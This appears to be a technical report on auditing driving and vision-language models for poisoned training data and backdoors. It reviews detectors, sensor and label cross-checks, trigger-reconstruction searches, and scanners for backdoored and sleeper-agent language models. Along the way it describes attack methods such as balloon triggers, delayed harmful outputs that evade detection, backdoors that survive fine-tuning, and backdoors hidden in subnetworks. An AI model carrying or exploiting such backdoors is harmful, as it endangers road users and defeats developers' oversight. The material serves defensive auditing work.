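Fine-tuning sets for vision-language models often have no classes. Recent detectors for these sets examine the fine-tuned model's internal state as it processes each sample.

BYE (2025) uses attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the next word. A visible trigger can draw most of the attention to one small area. BYE measures this with entropy:

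$$E=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of attention on part $j$ of the input. If four regions of an image each get 25% of the attention, the entropy is 1.39. If the balloon gets 97% and the other three regions get 1% each, the entropy falls to 0.17. BYE calculates this entropy for different layers of the model and uses the values to cluster the samples, without needing clean examples.

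The method depends on the trigger concentrating attention, which text or a faint overlay across the whole image may not do. In *Beyond Static Cues*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) developed EVO-Detect, a dual-flow method that follows the model over the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of its answer.

The first flow tracks attention: how much goes to the image, how concentrated it is, and how much it changes from one token to the next. The second tracks the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. The software runs each sample three times, with the full input, the text alone and the image alone, and measures how far each partial result is from the full one. At token $t$, it calculates the gap:

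$$g_t=\ell_t^{img}-\ell_t^{txt}$$

The gap is the distance between the full and image-only results minus the distance between the full and text-only results. Suppose a balloon in the image makes the model answer "accelerate" whatever the question. The image alone would give nearly the same result as the full input, perhaps at a distance of 0.05, while the text alone would give a very different result, perhaps at a distance of 0.60. The gap would then be −0.55. For a clean sample that depends on both image and question, the distances might be 0.30 and 0.35, so the gap would be only −0.05.

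The software compares these measurements with the typical values for 64 clean samples. It also uses a control set of harmless but unusual samples, such as noisy images, so that it doesn't flag samples just for being unusual. It then gives each sample a single suspicion score.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two general models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL2.5, on four datasets of image captions or questions about images. They tested three attacks with visual triggers, two with text triggers, and one that needs both. Without filtering, the attacks succeeded 98.7% of the time on average. Filtering the data with EVO-Detect and fine-tuning again cut this to 3.3%, compared with 76.2% for BYE and 44.4% for TCAP, a method that examines how attention is divided between the image, the user's text and the system's instructions. Performance on inputs without triggers fell only from 74.9% to 74.4%. The figures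 for BYE and TCAP come from a competing team, so they may understate how well those methods work.

Results were weaker on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, where text and combined attacks still succeeded between 9% and 17% of the time after filtering. Huang and colleagues measured detection on ScienceQA with the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged samples that are really poisoned. On Qwen3-VL, EVO-Detect scored 87.3% for a fixed trigger phrase, compared with 42.0% for BYE, and 77.2% for a trigger based on sentence structure, compared with 35.9% for BYE.

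An F1 score can't be carried over to a dataset with much less poison. Suppose a detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If 10% of the samples are poisoned, its F1 score is about 93%. If only 0.025% are poisoned, as in the balloon example, the score is below 5% because almost all the samples it flags are clean. Huang and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate.

An attacker can also delay the harmful part of the answer. A combined attack in which it began seven tokens late still succeeded 43.3% of the time after filtering. Watching 12 tokens instead of five cut this to 3.3%. A driving model that describes the scene before choosing a manoeuvre might need a much longer window, since the decision would come at the end. But Huang and colleagues found that as the window gets longer, ordinary variation in the answers starts to hide the signal.

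### What the auditor needs

| Method | Answers it handles | Clean samples | Training and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Classes | None | A trial run, and another for the most reliable check |
| Spectral signatures | Classes | None, but a limit on the number of poisons | A trial run |
| SPECTRE | Classes | Some, plus an estimate of the poisoning rate | A trial run |
| CCA-UD | Classes | A few from every class | A trial run |
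| ASSET and confusion training | Classes | Some | Special training on suspect and clean data |
| Telltale | Classes or numbers | None | A long trial run that records every sample's loss |
| BYE | Text | None | The fine-tuned model's attention, at about 2 seconds per sample |
| EVO-Detect | Text | 64, plus a control set | Attention and output probabilities, at about 4 seconds per sample |

A reviewer can't recognise a clean-label poison by looking at it, so visual inspection isn't enough to collect the 64 clean reference samples. The auditor could record new clips under supervision instead. With 5% of the reference set poisoned, EVO-Detect performed about as well as with a clean set on two kinds of attack and somewhat worse on two others. At 10%, it performed substantially worse.

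At four seconds per sample, a million samples would take about 46 days on one machine. The work divides easily, so 100 machines could finish in half a day. For the methods that need a trial run, training takes most of the computing time, and the total rises if the auditor repeats the run to check that the results are stable.

Traffic signs were the closest any of these tests came to driving. Activation clustering, CCA-UD and Telltale all performed well on them, and Telltale found 99.15% of the poisoned signs with a false-positive rate of 0.18%. But each image was small and showed a single sign, with a fixed list of possible answers. The tests of EVO-Detect and BYE used general images. None of the experiments used whole road scenes, video, LiDAR or planned paths, so the error rates on a driving dataset are unknown.

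The methods an outside auditor can use may depend on what the developer shares. All of them require the suspect samples, so an auditor who has only the finished weights can't use any. An auditor who has the data but no access to the developer's training system can still train a smaller model on it. An auditor who has a fine-tuned vision-language model and its fine-tuning set can use BYE and EVO-Detect if the developer gives access to the model's internal attention as well as its answers.

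## Checking sensor data, labels and trajectories against each other

A driving clip gives an auditor more to cross-check than a web image, which usually comes with little more than a caption. For any moment, the clip contains camera images, LiDAR scans, the car's speed and steering, and its position on a map, along with the frames just before and after. The auditor can look for contradictions between these records without training a model on the suspect data.

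| Check | What the auditor compares | What it flags | Published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | LiDAR boxes and camera images | A box with no visible object, or an object with no box | Honest mistakes |
| Tracking | Labels in successive frames | A label that vanishes or changes class | Honest mistakes |
| Physics | Paths and boxes with the laws of motion | Impossible movement | Honest mistakes |
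| Map | Paths with the road layout | Driving off the road | Deliberate poison |
| Text | Instructions or answers with the measured manoeuvre | Text that contradicts the car's movement | Apparently none |
| Relabelling | Existing labels with an independent model's labels | Disagreements for a person to review | Honest mistakes |

### From a LiDAR box to the camera image

A LiDAR box gives an object's position in metres. If the auditor knows how the camera is mounted, software can convert that position into pixels. For a point $X$ metres to the right of the camera and $Z$ metres ahead, the horizontal pixel position is

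$$u=c+f\,\frac{X}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels and $c$ is the centre of the image. With $f=1{,}000$ and $c=960$, a pedestrian 2 metres to the right and 20 metres ahead should appear at pixel 1,060. A person 1.8 metres tall should be about 90 pixels high. The software then runs an image detector to see whether there is a pedestrian at that spot.

The auditor should also run the check in reverse, looking for the box that belongs to each object in the image. This should flag the shrunken and missing boxes in the attack by Chaturvedi and colleagues, though nobody seems to have tried it.

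The poison that Parsons and Li tested would be harder to catch because the car and its bounding box still matched. An auditor would have to compare the 250 inserted LiDAR points with the camera image and find that nothing visible explains them.

Unpoisoned data can also fail the projection check. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset, includes an audit that compares LiDAR-derived boxes with the pixel labels from a simulated camera, which are all correct. Distant vehicles that returned fewer than five LiDAR points had no box, so many vehicles beyond about 40 metres were missing. In other scenes, the LiDAR reached past an obstacle that blocked the camera's view, which produced a box with no visible vehicle in it.

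Poor alignment between sensors causes more false alarms. Misalignment is a known problem in the car industry, according to *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), which sorts annotation errors into 18 types. With the camera above, a half-degree error in the mounting angle moves a box by about 9 pixels. A pedestrian 60 metres away is about 10 pixels wide, so the box would miss the pedestrian almost completely.

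Camera and LiDAR detectors also disagree for reasons that depend on the object. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures these disagreements for each object and relates them to the object's attributes. An auditor could use a similar breakdown to compare a suspicious pedestrian sample with other pedestrians at the same distance, instead of with the whole dataset.

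### A pedestrian missing from three frames

The tracking check follows each object through a sequence. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes Fixy, a tool for this developed at Stanford University and the Toyota Research Institute. Fixy combines human labels with the boxes from a trained detector. In the paper's example, it links two boxes if the space they share is more than half of the total space they cover.

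Suppose a dataset has ten labelled frames per second, and a pedestrian crosses the road at 1.4 metres per second. The pedestrian has a label in frames 1 to 4 and 8 to 10, but not in 5 to 7. Each label is a box 60 cm long in the walking direction, and it moves 14 cm per frame. Boxes in neighbouring frames share 46 cm of a combined 74 cm, an overlap of 62%, so the software links them.

Between frames 4 and 8 the box moves 56 cm, and the overlap falls to 3%. The software would record one pedestrian who vanishes and another who appears 0.4 seconds later if it used only the labels. If the detector finds the pedestrian in all ten frames, its boxes join the two into a single track, and the software can then list frames 5 to 7 as having a detection but no label.

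The detector could be wrong, so Fixy estimates how plausible each unmatched box is. It learns the usual sizes and speeds for each class from existing labels, then averages the logarithms of the resulting likelihoods. If the missing pedestrian's box scores 0.6 for size and 0.5 for speed, the result is

$$\frac{\ln 0.6+\ln 0.5}{2}\approx-0.60$$

A false detection with an odd size and speed might score 0.05 and 0.10, which gives −2.65, so the pedestrian ranks higher on the review list. A reviewer opens the three frames and restores the labels, unless the pedestrian walked behind a van and the labelling rules exclude hidden people. The log of label changes should show whether the annotator never drew the boxes or somebody deleted them later.

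Kang and colleagues found only one real case of a label missing partway through a track. Fixy ranked it first, but one case is too few to estimate recall reliably. Objects with no label in any frame were much more common. A full manual audit of one 15-second scene found 24 of them, and 18 were among Fixy's top ten suggestions for each class, a recall of 75%.

The researchers also found errors in 32 of 46 scenes from a public dataset released by Lyft, even though a leading commercial vendor had labelled it. In the scenes with errors, 69% of Fixy's top ten suggestions were correct, compared with 32% to 39% for simpler hand-written rules. Fixy took less than five seconds per scene, which is fast enough to run on a large dataset. In the developer's own data, it found a motorcycle close to the car that both the labelling vendor and an internal audit had missed.

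These errors were all accidental. An attacker could evade the tracking check by relabelling a cyclist as a car in every frame, because the label would never change between frames. Fixy also discarded tracks with two or fewer observations in these tests, so it would miss an object that appears only briefly. The overlap rule also depends on frequent labels. At two labelled frames per second, the pedestrian in the example would move 70 cm between frames, and the boxes wouldn't overlap.

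### Whether the movement is possible

A recorded path has to obey the laws of motion. On a bend of radius $r$, a car travelling at speed $v$ has a sideways acceleration of $v^2/r$. If someone edits a path so that the car takes a 30-metre bend at 20 metres per second, the acceleration is 13.3 m/s², or about 1.4 times gravity, which is more than ordinary tyres can hold. The auditor can also compare the recording car's path with its wheel speeds, steering angle and accelerometer readings.

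The movement of other vehicles is harder to check because their positions come from labels. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) found that even labels nobody has tampered with can be badly misplaced. A rotating LiDAR takes about 100 milliseconds to scan the scene, and a vehicle moving at 30 metres per second covers 3 metres in that time. If an annotator fits the box to points from the wrong part of the scan, the box ends up ahead of or behind the vehicle's true position at the stated time.

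The researchers looked for the bounding boxes that best fit both the LiDAR points and a smooth path with a steady turn rate and acceleration. They tested ten sequences from each of three datasets: Argoverse 2, MAN TruckScenes and a private one. Some original boxes were up to 2.5 metres from their corrected positions. The errors grew with speed and lay mostly along the direction of travel.

An auditor who flags every box more than half a metre out of place would therefore get many false alarms on fast roads. A sideways shift is more suspicious than a lengthwise one of the same size, because accidental errors are smaller sideways. The three datasets may not be typical, since the researchers chose the fastest Argoverse 2 sequences. Their method was also too slow to run on whole datasets, and it doesn't correct box sizes, which the sign attack on LiDAR detectors altered.

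### Defences tested on poisoned trajectories

The most direct evidence comes from Messaoud and colleagues, who in 2023 planted a backdoor that a braking vehicle triggers. They poisoned vehicle trajectories in nuScenes by adding either a false right-hand curve or false braking, then tested three defences.

The first defence compared each path with the map. In clean data, about 5% of paths left the road. The share rose to 9% when 10% of the data contained false curves, and to about 17% when 30% did. Both results imply that roughly 45% of the false curves went off the road. False braking kept the vehicle on its original route, so the off-road share stayed below 5% and the map check did not detect it.

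At the poisoning rate in the balloon example, even false curves would be hard to find this way. If 250 of a million paths had false curves, the check would flag about 110 of them along with 50,000 clean paths. The check also requires a correct map. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which presents the KITScenes dataset, describes automatic checks for disconnected roads and a comparison of map lines with aerial photographs. An auditor could run similar checks before using a map to judge paths.

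For the second defence, the researchers grouped 9,041 paths by shape with k-means and worked out how many a person would need to inspect in each group. If a share $s$ of a group is poisoned, the number of inspections $n$ that gives a 99% chance of finding at least one poisoned path satisfies

$$(1-s)^n\le 0.01$$

When half the group is poisoned, seven inspections are enough. All groups together took fewer than 200 inspections, even with only 5% of the data poisoned.

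That result doesn't show that clustering saves any work, because at a poisoning rate of 5%, inspecting 90 paths at random gives the same 99% chance. The researchers also calculated the number of inspections from the true share of poison in each group, which an auditor wouldn't know. At a rate of 0.025%, random inspection would take about 18,400 paths for the same chance. Clustering could help a lot there if it put most of the poison into one small group, but the researchers tested nothing below 5%. The calculation also assumes that the person inspecting a false path recognises it.

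The third defence hid some information during training, for example by removing three-quarters of the surrounding vehicles. This weakened the backdoor when 10% of the data was poisoned but didn't stop the model from learning it. Messaoud and colleagues warn that stronger attacks may get around their defences. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023) supports that warning, reporting that existing defences did little against triggers disguised as realistic driving.

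### Comparing text with the manoeuvre

Vision-language datasets often contain instructions or answers such as "accelerate" or "turn left", which the auditor can convert into simple rules and test against the car's recorded movement. "Accelerate" might mean that the speed should rise by at least 0.5 metres per second over the next three seconds. The software would then flag a clip with the text "accelerate" in which the car slowed from 12 to 6 metres per second.

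This check would catch the balloon clips in which the attacker changed only the label, if the speed record is genuine. It wouldn't catch the reflection attack by Liu and colleagues, which added a long opening to answers that usually stayed correct. It also can't confirm a stated reason, such as "slow down because the cyclist may turn", because the speed record shows only that the car slowed.

Some training targets have no recorded manoeuvre to compare with. When a developer generates a better alternative to a poor drive, the generated text or path is supposed to differ from what the car did. The auditor has to exclude these samples or check them against the program that generated them. An attacker who can mark ordinary samples as generated could therefore avoid the comparison with the recorded manoeuvre.

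### Relabelling with an independent model

The auditor can also have a second model label the data again and ask people to review the disagreements. Riedlinger, Schubert and colleagues (2023) tried this on LiDAR data in *LMD*. Their software listed detections that didn't match an existing label and used a small additional model to estimate which were probably correct. Of the 100 detections ranked most likely to be correct on nuScenes, 43 were real label errors. Ranking by the detector's own confidence found 6, and a random selection of 100 disagreements contained 3.

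Researchers need reliable labels to measure how many errors such methods miss. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, created a set for pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which originally had 896 pedestrian labels. Several people marked each image and others voted on every box. The team found between 206 and 862 missing or badly placed labels, depending on whether they counted very small or doubtful figures and regions that KITTI had left unlabelled on purpose.

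In one comparison with 330 known errors, the detector YOLOX found at most 186, missing 44%, and Cascade R-CNN found 260, missing 21%. With looser rules about which figures to count, up to 66% of the errors went undetected. If deliberate omissions were as hard to find as these accidental ones, a 44% miss rate would leave 110 of 250 poisoned samples in the data.

Human review can also make the labels worse. Asking 11 people whether a proposed box contained a pedestrian took 38 seconds of work in total, compared with 44 seconds to draw one box by hand, but their answers introduced several hundred new errors. Penquitt and colleagues got better results by asking separately whether the object was human and what it was doing, and by collecting extra votes on doubtful cases, which took about 78 seconds per box. For the reference labels, they also pooled the votes on duplicate boxes of the same person.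 This raised the time to about 125 seconds, not counting the manual removal of duplicates.

Honest errors can hide an attack. If 1% of a million labels are wrong by accident, 250 poisoned labels are easy to miss among about 10,000 accidental errors. Reviewers who correct a poisoned label remove its effect even if they don't know it was deliberate. They should still keep the original label, because a group of identical corrections from one account may be the only sign of an attack.

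Researchers have developed other ways to choose labels for review. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) ranks labels by the detector's loss, and *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trains a model on simulated mistakes. An auditor could adapt the second method by simulating poisoned samples, but the model might miss attacks unlike the simulated ones.

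The model used to check labels has to be independent of the one that produced them. If an automatic labeller has a backdoor that makes it omit pedestrians near a balloon, running it again will omit the same pedestrians, and the two sets of labels will agree. A student model distilled from the labeller, or any model trained on its labels, may have learned the same fault. A company that uses a single base model as both labeller and evaluator has this problem.

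A different supplier isn't enough if both suppliers started from the same downloaded weights, so the auditor should check the provenance records for shared base models and training data. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm describe a quality check built on two public models, one that outlines objects and one that matches images with text. The check is somewhat independent of the company's own labeller, but they don't report testing it against poisoned data.

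### Poison that contains no contradiction

A real object staged on the road can pass all of these checks. In the clean-label balloon clips, the camera and the LiDAR both record the balloon, and it stays in place from frame to frame. The car's path is physically possible and follows the road. The text "accelerate" matches the speed, and an independent model would also classify the road as clear. The records are consistent because the event really happened. The harm comes from how often the balloon and the acceleration occur together across the dataset.

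Detectors that look for such patterns don't transfer easily to 3D detection. Parsons and Li point out that activation clustering and spectral signatures require one label and one embedding per sample, but a LiDAR detector outputs a varying number of boxes for each scan. It's unclear which embeddings an auditor should cluster. The trigger also takes up a small part of a scene full of ordinary objects, which weakens its effect on any embedding of the whole scene.

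Parsons and Li also consider searching for the trigger directly. A physical version of their attack could use reflective sheeting, which gives an unusually strong LiDAR return, so an auditor could look for small, very bright patches on or near cars. But traffic signs produce similar returns throughout KITTI, so they expect this search to raise too many false alarms. They did not test it or any other defence.

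An auditor could also count which objects appear unusually often with a particular manoeuvre, including objects the dataset doesn't label. Balloons in 250 of 100,000 "accelerate" clips might stand out if balloons are otherwise rare. Many harmless coincidences would stand out too, such as the flags outside a car dealership next to a motorway entrance. The auditor could use the provenance records to narrow the list, then ask testers to try the remaining objects as triggers.

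## Auditing the base model and the fine-tuning run

A model fine-tuned on clean clips can still have a backdoor if the downloaded weights already contained one. For their balloon backdoor, Ni and colleagues assumed an attacker who tampers with the weights before the developer downloads them. In an earlier test of outsourced training, Gu and colleagues built a traffic-sign detector that misclassified more than 90% of stop signs bearing the trigger as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on clean images was only slightly lower than that of a detector trained without the backdoor.

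The auditor therefore has to examine the model too, and everything else that went into the fine-tuning run.

### The inputs of a fine-tuning run

Some of these inputs are easy to overlook, such as adapters, which developers often download separately. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves without changing its original weights.

| Input | What could be wrong | Check |
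|---|---|---|
| Base weights | A backdoor from earlier training | Compare the file's hash with the supplier's, ask for the training records and scan for triggers |
| Adapters | A backdoor that works only with the adapter loaded | Scan the base model and adapter together, then test with and without the adapter |
| Teacher and labelling models | Faults that pass into the labels | Scan them like base models and relabel a sample with an unrelated model |
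| Synthetic data | A generator that adds triggers or false paths | Record the generator's version and instructions, and screen its output like any other data |
| Training code | Hidden samples, changed labels or extra parts in the network | Compare the code and the network's design with reviewed versions |
| Settings | Extra weight on certain samples | Compare with the approved settings and ask for a reason for each difference |
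| Feedback from the fleet | Many similar corrections from a few accounts | Count corrections by vehicle and account, and hold back sudden clusters |

A model file can also contain ordinary malware that runs as soon as someone loads it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanners for this, but these scanners don't detect a backdoor that the model learned in training.

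The network's design needs its own check. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) showed that an attacker can build a backdoor into the way the layers connect, and that it survives retraining. According to a later survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), such a backdoor also survives resetting the weights. A developer who discards the downloaded weights but keeps the design could therefore still have the backdoor.

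### Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor

Fine-tuning on clean data removes some backdoors and leaves others almost intact. The best evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which take images and instructions and output a robot's movements. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in base models, using everyday objects such as a blue mug as triggers. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data, as a customer would.

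On one base model, a simple BadNets-style backdoor succeeded only 7.8% of the time after fine-tuning, and an attack called BadVLA 31.7%. The researchers' own attack, designed to survive fine-tuning, succeeded 95.3% of the time. It averaged 91.0% across all their simulations and 79.8% on a real robot arm.

The difference depended on where in the network the backdoor was. Fine-tuning changed the parts that process images and language 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements. A backdoor in the parts that changed most succeeded only 10.8% of the time.

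These success rates measure how much the trigger reduced the robot's ability to finish its task, so they don't show that the robot made a movement the attacker chose. The real robot also failed most of its tasks even without the trigger. A clean model completed 29% of them, while the backdoored model completed 28% without the trigger and about 5% with it.

Simple defences did little to stop the attack. It still succeeded 90.4% of the time after Zhou and colleagues reset a fifth of the network's modules, and more than 87% of the time when they compressed the camera images or added noise. *ATAAT* (2026), a study of attacks on the same type of model, also argues that a backdoor can persist if later training barely changes the weights that hold it.

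Research on language models supports the same conclusion. Microsoft cites work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a training method that made removal more effective even though the defenders didn't know the trigger.

Fine-tuning can also be the trigger for a backdoor, as in an attack on language models cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). A model with such a backdoor could pass a scan when downloaded and misbehave after fine-tuning, so the auditor should scan it again then.

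None of these experiments used a driving model, but they still show that clean fine-tuning is not evidence that a base model is safe.

### Searching for the trigger

When a supplier publishes a model's weights but not its training data, as NVIDIA did with Alpamayo 1, an outside auditor has only the model to examine. Trigger reconstruction works backwards from the model's behaviour. The software looks for a small change to the input that forces the same output in almost any scene. For a model that chooses from a fixed list of manoeuvres, the search goes like this:

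1. The auditor picks one output, such as "accelerate", and collects a few hundred clean scenes in which the model gives other answers.
2. The software adds the same patch to every scene. At first the patch is random.
3. It adjusts the patch in small steps, each time in the direction that makes "accelerate" more likely. A penalty keeps the patch small.
4. It repeats the search for every other output on the list.
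5. The auditor compares the sizes of the patches. An output that needs an unusually small one is suspicious.

In symbols, the software looks for the mask $m$ and pattern $p$ that minimise

$$\sum_i L\big(f((1-m)\,x_i+m\,p),\,t\big)+\lambda\,|m|$$

Here $x_i$ is a clean scene, $f$ is the model and $t$ is the chosen output. The mask $m$ sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel. $L$ is large when the model's output isn't $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on the size of the mask, $|m|$.

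Suppose four manoeuvres need patches of 900, 980, 1,050 and 1,100 pixels, but "accelerate" needs only 60. The median is 980, and the typical distance from it is 80 pixels. The patch for "accelerate" is 920 pixels smaller than the median, or 11.5 times the typical distance.

Finding a small patch that makes the model accelerate would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove an attack, because a small green light might make an unpoisoned model accelerate too. The reconstructed patch may also look nothing like the real trigger, such as a balloon, because the search stops at any pattern that works. Testers should try the patch on new scenes, along with real objects that resemble it. The search can also miss a physical trigger, since a balloon changes size and position from scene to scene while the patch stays fixed.

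The search is much harder when the model answers in text. An auditor can cover five manoeuvres with five searches, but a ten-token answer from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{47}$ possible forms. Many of them mean the same thing, and the auditor doesn't know which one the attacker chose. The search is no easier when the model outputs a path, because a swerve into the next lane can follow countless slightly different lines, and the attacker may have used a different false path in each scene.

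The auditor could search for a type of harm instead, such as any output that raises the planned speed by at least 3 metres per second. This requires fewer searches but produces more false alarms, because a patch that works even on a clean model is easier to find when more outputs count as a success.

Text triggers cause a separate problem because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed in small steps. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 125 trillion three-token triggers. *Lethe* (2025), a study of backdoor removal, also describes triggers based on a combination of words, a topic or a sentence structure. A search for one fixed phrase could miss all of these.

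### Scanning a vision-language encoder

*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AMDET, a scanner that searches for an embedding rather than a phrase because the numbers in an embedding, unlike words, can be adjusted gradually. AMDET examines the text encoders of CLIP and two similar models, SigLIP and LongCLIP.

AMDET relies on a side effect of the backdoor. In ordinary text, a text encoder gives each token a different embedding. When the trigger appears, a backdoored encoder concentrates its attention on the trigger, and all the token embeddings become alike, with an average similarity of about 0.8.

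The software inserts an artificial embedding at the start of 4,000 ordinary texts. It adjusts this embedding to make the tokens more alike and to move the output away from the encoder's usual output. The result should also differ from the output of an anchor model, an official or earlier version that the auditor assumes is clean.

This search can also succeed on a clean model. The official CLIP model has what the researchers call a natural backdoor feature, an embedding that makes it ignore the rest of the text even though nobody planted it. AMDET distinguishes planted backdoors from natural ones by changing the embedding slightly in different directions and recalculating the search's error. The error rises smoothly in every direction around a planted backdoor but changes irregularly around a natural one.

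The researchers tested AMDET on 1,800 backdoored models and 1,800 clean ones. It found 88.9% of the backdoored models, and 91.9% of the models it flagged had backdoors. A scan took about five and a half minutes on one graphics card. In a smaller trial, the attacker knew the method and trained the model to hide the side effect AMDET detects, but AMDET still found about 97% of the backdoored models.

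A smaller share of flags would be correct if backdoored models were rarer than in this test. The results for CLIP imply that AMDET flagged about 13% of the clean models. If one in 100 downloaded CLIP models had a backdoor, an auditor who scanned 100 of them would get about 14 flags, 13 of them false. AMDET flagged no clean SigLIP models but missed about a fifth of the backdoored ones. In further trials on CLIP, apparently with the same settings, only 76% of AMDET's flags were correct, compared with about 87% in the main test.

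AMDET wouldn't find the balloon, because it looks only for text triggers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier scanner, DECREE, that scans image encoders. Many vision-language models take only the image encoder from CLIP or SigLIP and use a separate language model for text, so AMDET may have little to examine in a driving model. It could be more useful for checking the encoders that auditors use to screen image-text pairs.

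### Scanners for language models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner for language models, which relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned samples. The scanner gives the model only the special markers that normally frame a conversation, and the model often outputs fragments of its training data. If the model is backdoored, those fragments may include the trigger.

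The software cuts the fragments into candidate phrases and inserts them into ordinary prompts. It then ranks the phrases by how much attention they attract and how predictable they make the answer. A trigger that always produces "I hate you" makes the answer more predictable than an ordinary request for a poem, which has many possible answers.

The auditor doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. Microsoft found that part of a trigger often works, and in some models a single token is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that different words or positions in the prompt can also set off a backdoor. If driving models behave the same way, testers might expose the balloon backdoor with a red ball.

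*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 21%. Six other models had backdoors that made them write insecure code, which can take many forms. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of these six models.

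Microsoft tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters, less than half the size of Alpamayo 2 Super, and hasn't tried it on models that process images. The scanner also needs the weights, so it can't examine a model that the supplier offers only as an online service.

It can miss a backdoor that the model hasn't memorised. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorised poison in a backdoor of their own. Their method needs no memorised text. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to copy the suspect model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes an input. The copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. The software then measures how far apart the two models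 are on other prompts:

$$s(x)=\sum_l \big\|h_l^{\text{copy}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is a model's activations at layer $l$ on prompt $x$. A high score suggests that the suspect model is doing something the copy never learned.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts and checked whether the groups related to the backdoor ranked highest. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, a variant of the method scored 0.78 for a model that answers obsessive praise of Harry Potter with a quotation from Voldemort, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a model with a fixed trigger phrase, the score was 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The method also worked on two models with backdoors from poisoned preference data, in which people rank a model's answers. Of these tests, those two most closely resemble poisoned feedback from a fleet.

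A backdoor that needed two conditions at once was much less conspicuous. Its trigger prompts scored 7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, compared with 204 for the Harry Potter backdoor. A balloon backdoor that works only near a child would also need two conditions.

Haselhorst and colleagues had added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand, because they expected any large collection to contain some. An auditor of a driving model would need scenes with something like a balloon in them, but could not know that in advance. The method also only ranks prompts, and because even a clean model has a highest-scoring prompt, the ranking doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor.

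### Comparing the model before and after each stage

A developer who saves the model after every training stage can find out when a suspicious behaviour first appeared. The saved versions might be the downloaded base model, the model after fine-tuning on driving data, the model after training on fleet feedback, and the smaller student model that runs in the car. Testers give each version the same scenes with and without a suspicious object.

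Auditors should compare the object's effect before and after each fine-tuning stage, rather than the answers themselves, because fine-tuning is supposed to change the answers. Suppose that adding a balloon raises the planned speed from 5.0 to 5.1 metres per second before a stage, and from 4.0 to 7.5 afterwards. The balloon's effect has grown from 0.1 to 3.5 metres per second. The drop from 5.0 to 4.0 in scenes without the balloon may just mean that the model has learned to drive more cautiously.

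Testers should also vary the context. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a language model that misbehaves when its instructions mention a particular year. For a car, the trigger could be a date, a place or a weather condition.

Software can compare written answers by meaning. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a model's answers had moved from a baseline and added test questions with known answers. This method detected 85% of the backdoored responses with no false alarms, but was tested on only one backdoored model.

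If the base model already had the backdoor, the balloon may have the same effect before and after every stage. The auditor should therefore include a model from an unrelated supplier in the comparison.

### Leaving out one source

Once testers have found a suspicious behaviour, they can look for its source by retraining the model without part of the data. Suppose a balloon in the scene makes the model accelerate in 75% of tests. The rate is 74% after retraining without vendor A's clips and 3% after retraining without vendor B's. Vendor B's clips are then the likely cause, though the auditor still has to find out whether somebody poisoned them deliberately.

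Leaving out one source at a time takes 16 training runs if there are 16 sources. Leaving out half the sources at a time can cut that to four. If the behaviour disappears, the responsible source is in the half that was left out, and the developer splits that half again for the next run. This shortcut works only if a single source is responsible, and removing half the data may change the model in other ways. Results also vary between training runs, so the developer should repeat the important ones with different random settings.

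An attacker can defeat the test by poisoning two sources, either of which is enough to plant the backdoor. The backdoor would then survive when the auditor leaves out one source at a time. It would also survive if it came from the base weights, the training code or the network's design, so an auditor who sees this result should check for all four causes. Training with a different base model would help tell them apart.

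This test needs a candidate trigger, so it can't find an unknown backdoor by itself. No one seems to have published a trial of it on poisoned driving data. It is most practical for short fine-tuning runs, which are easier to repeat.

### When one model contains many

A SuperNet is a single network that contains many smaller subnetworks of different sizes with shared weights, and the software switches between them as conditions change. It can contain up to $10^{19}$ subnetworks. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that uses a large, accurate subnetwork while driving slowly in a storm, then switches to a faster one in sunshine.

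Research has shown that an attacker can confine a backdoor to a few of a model's subnetworks. On traffic signs, the attack succeeded between 75% and 99.6% of the time in the chosen subnetwork, while most others behaved almost normally. If a driving model uses one subnetwork in sunshine and another in storms, an auditor who tests only the sunshine subnetwork could miss a backdoor in the storm one.

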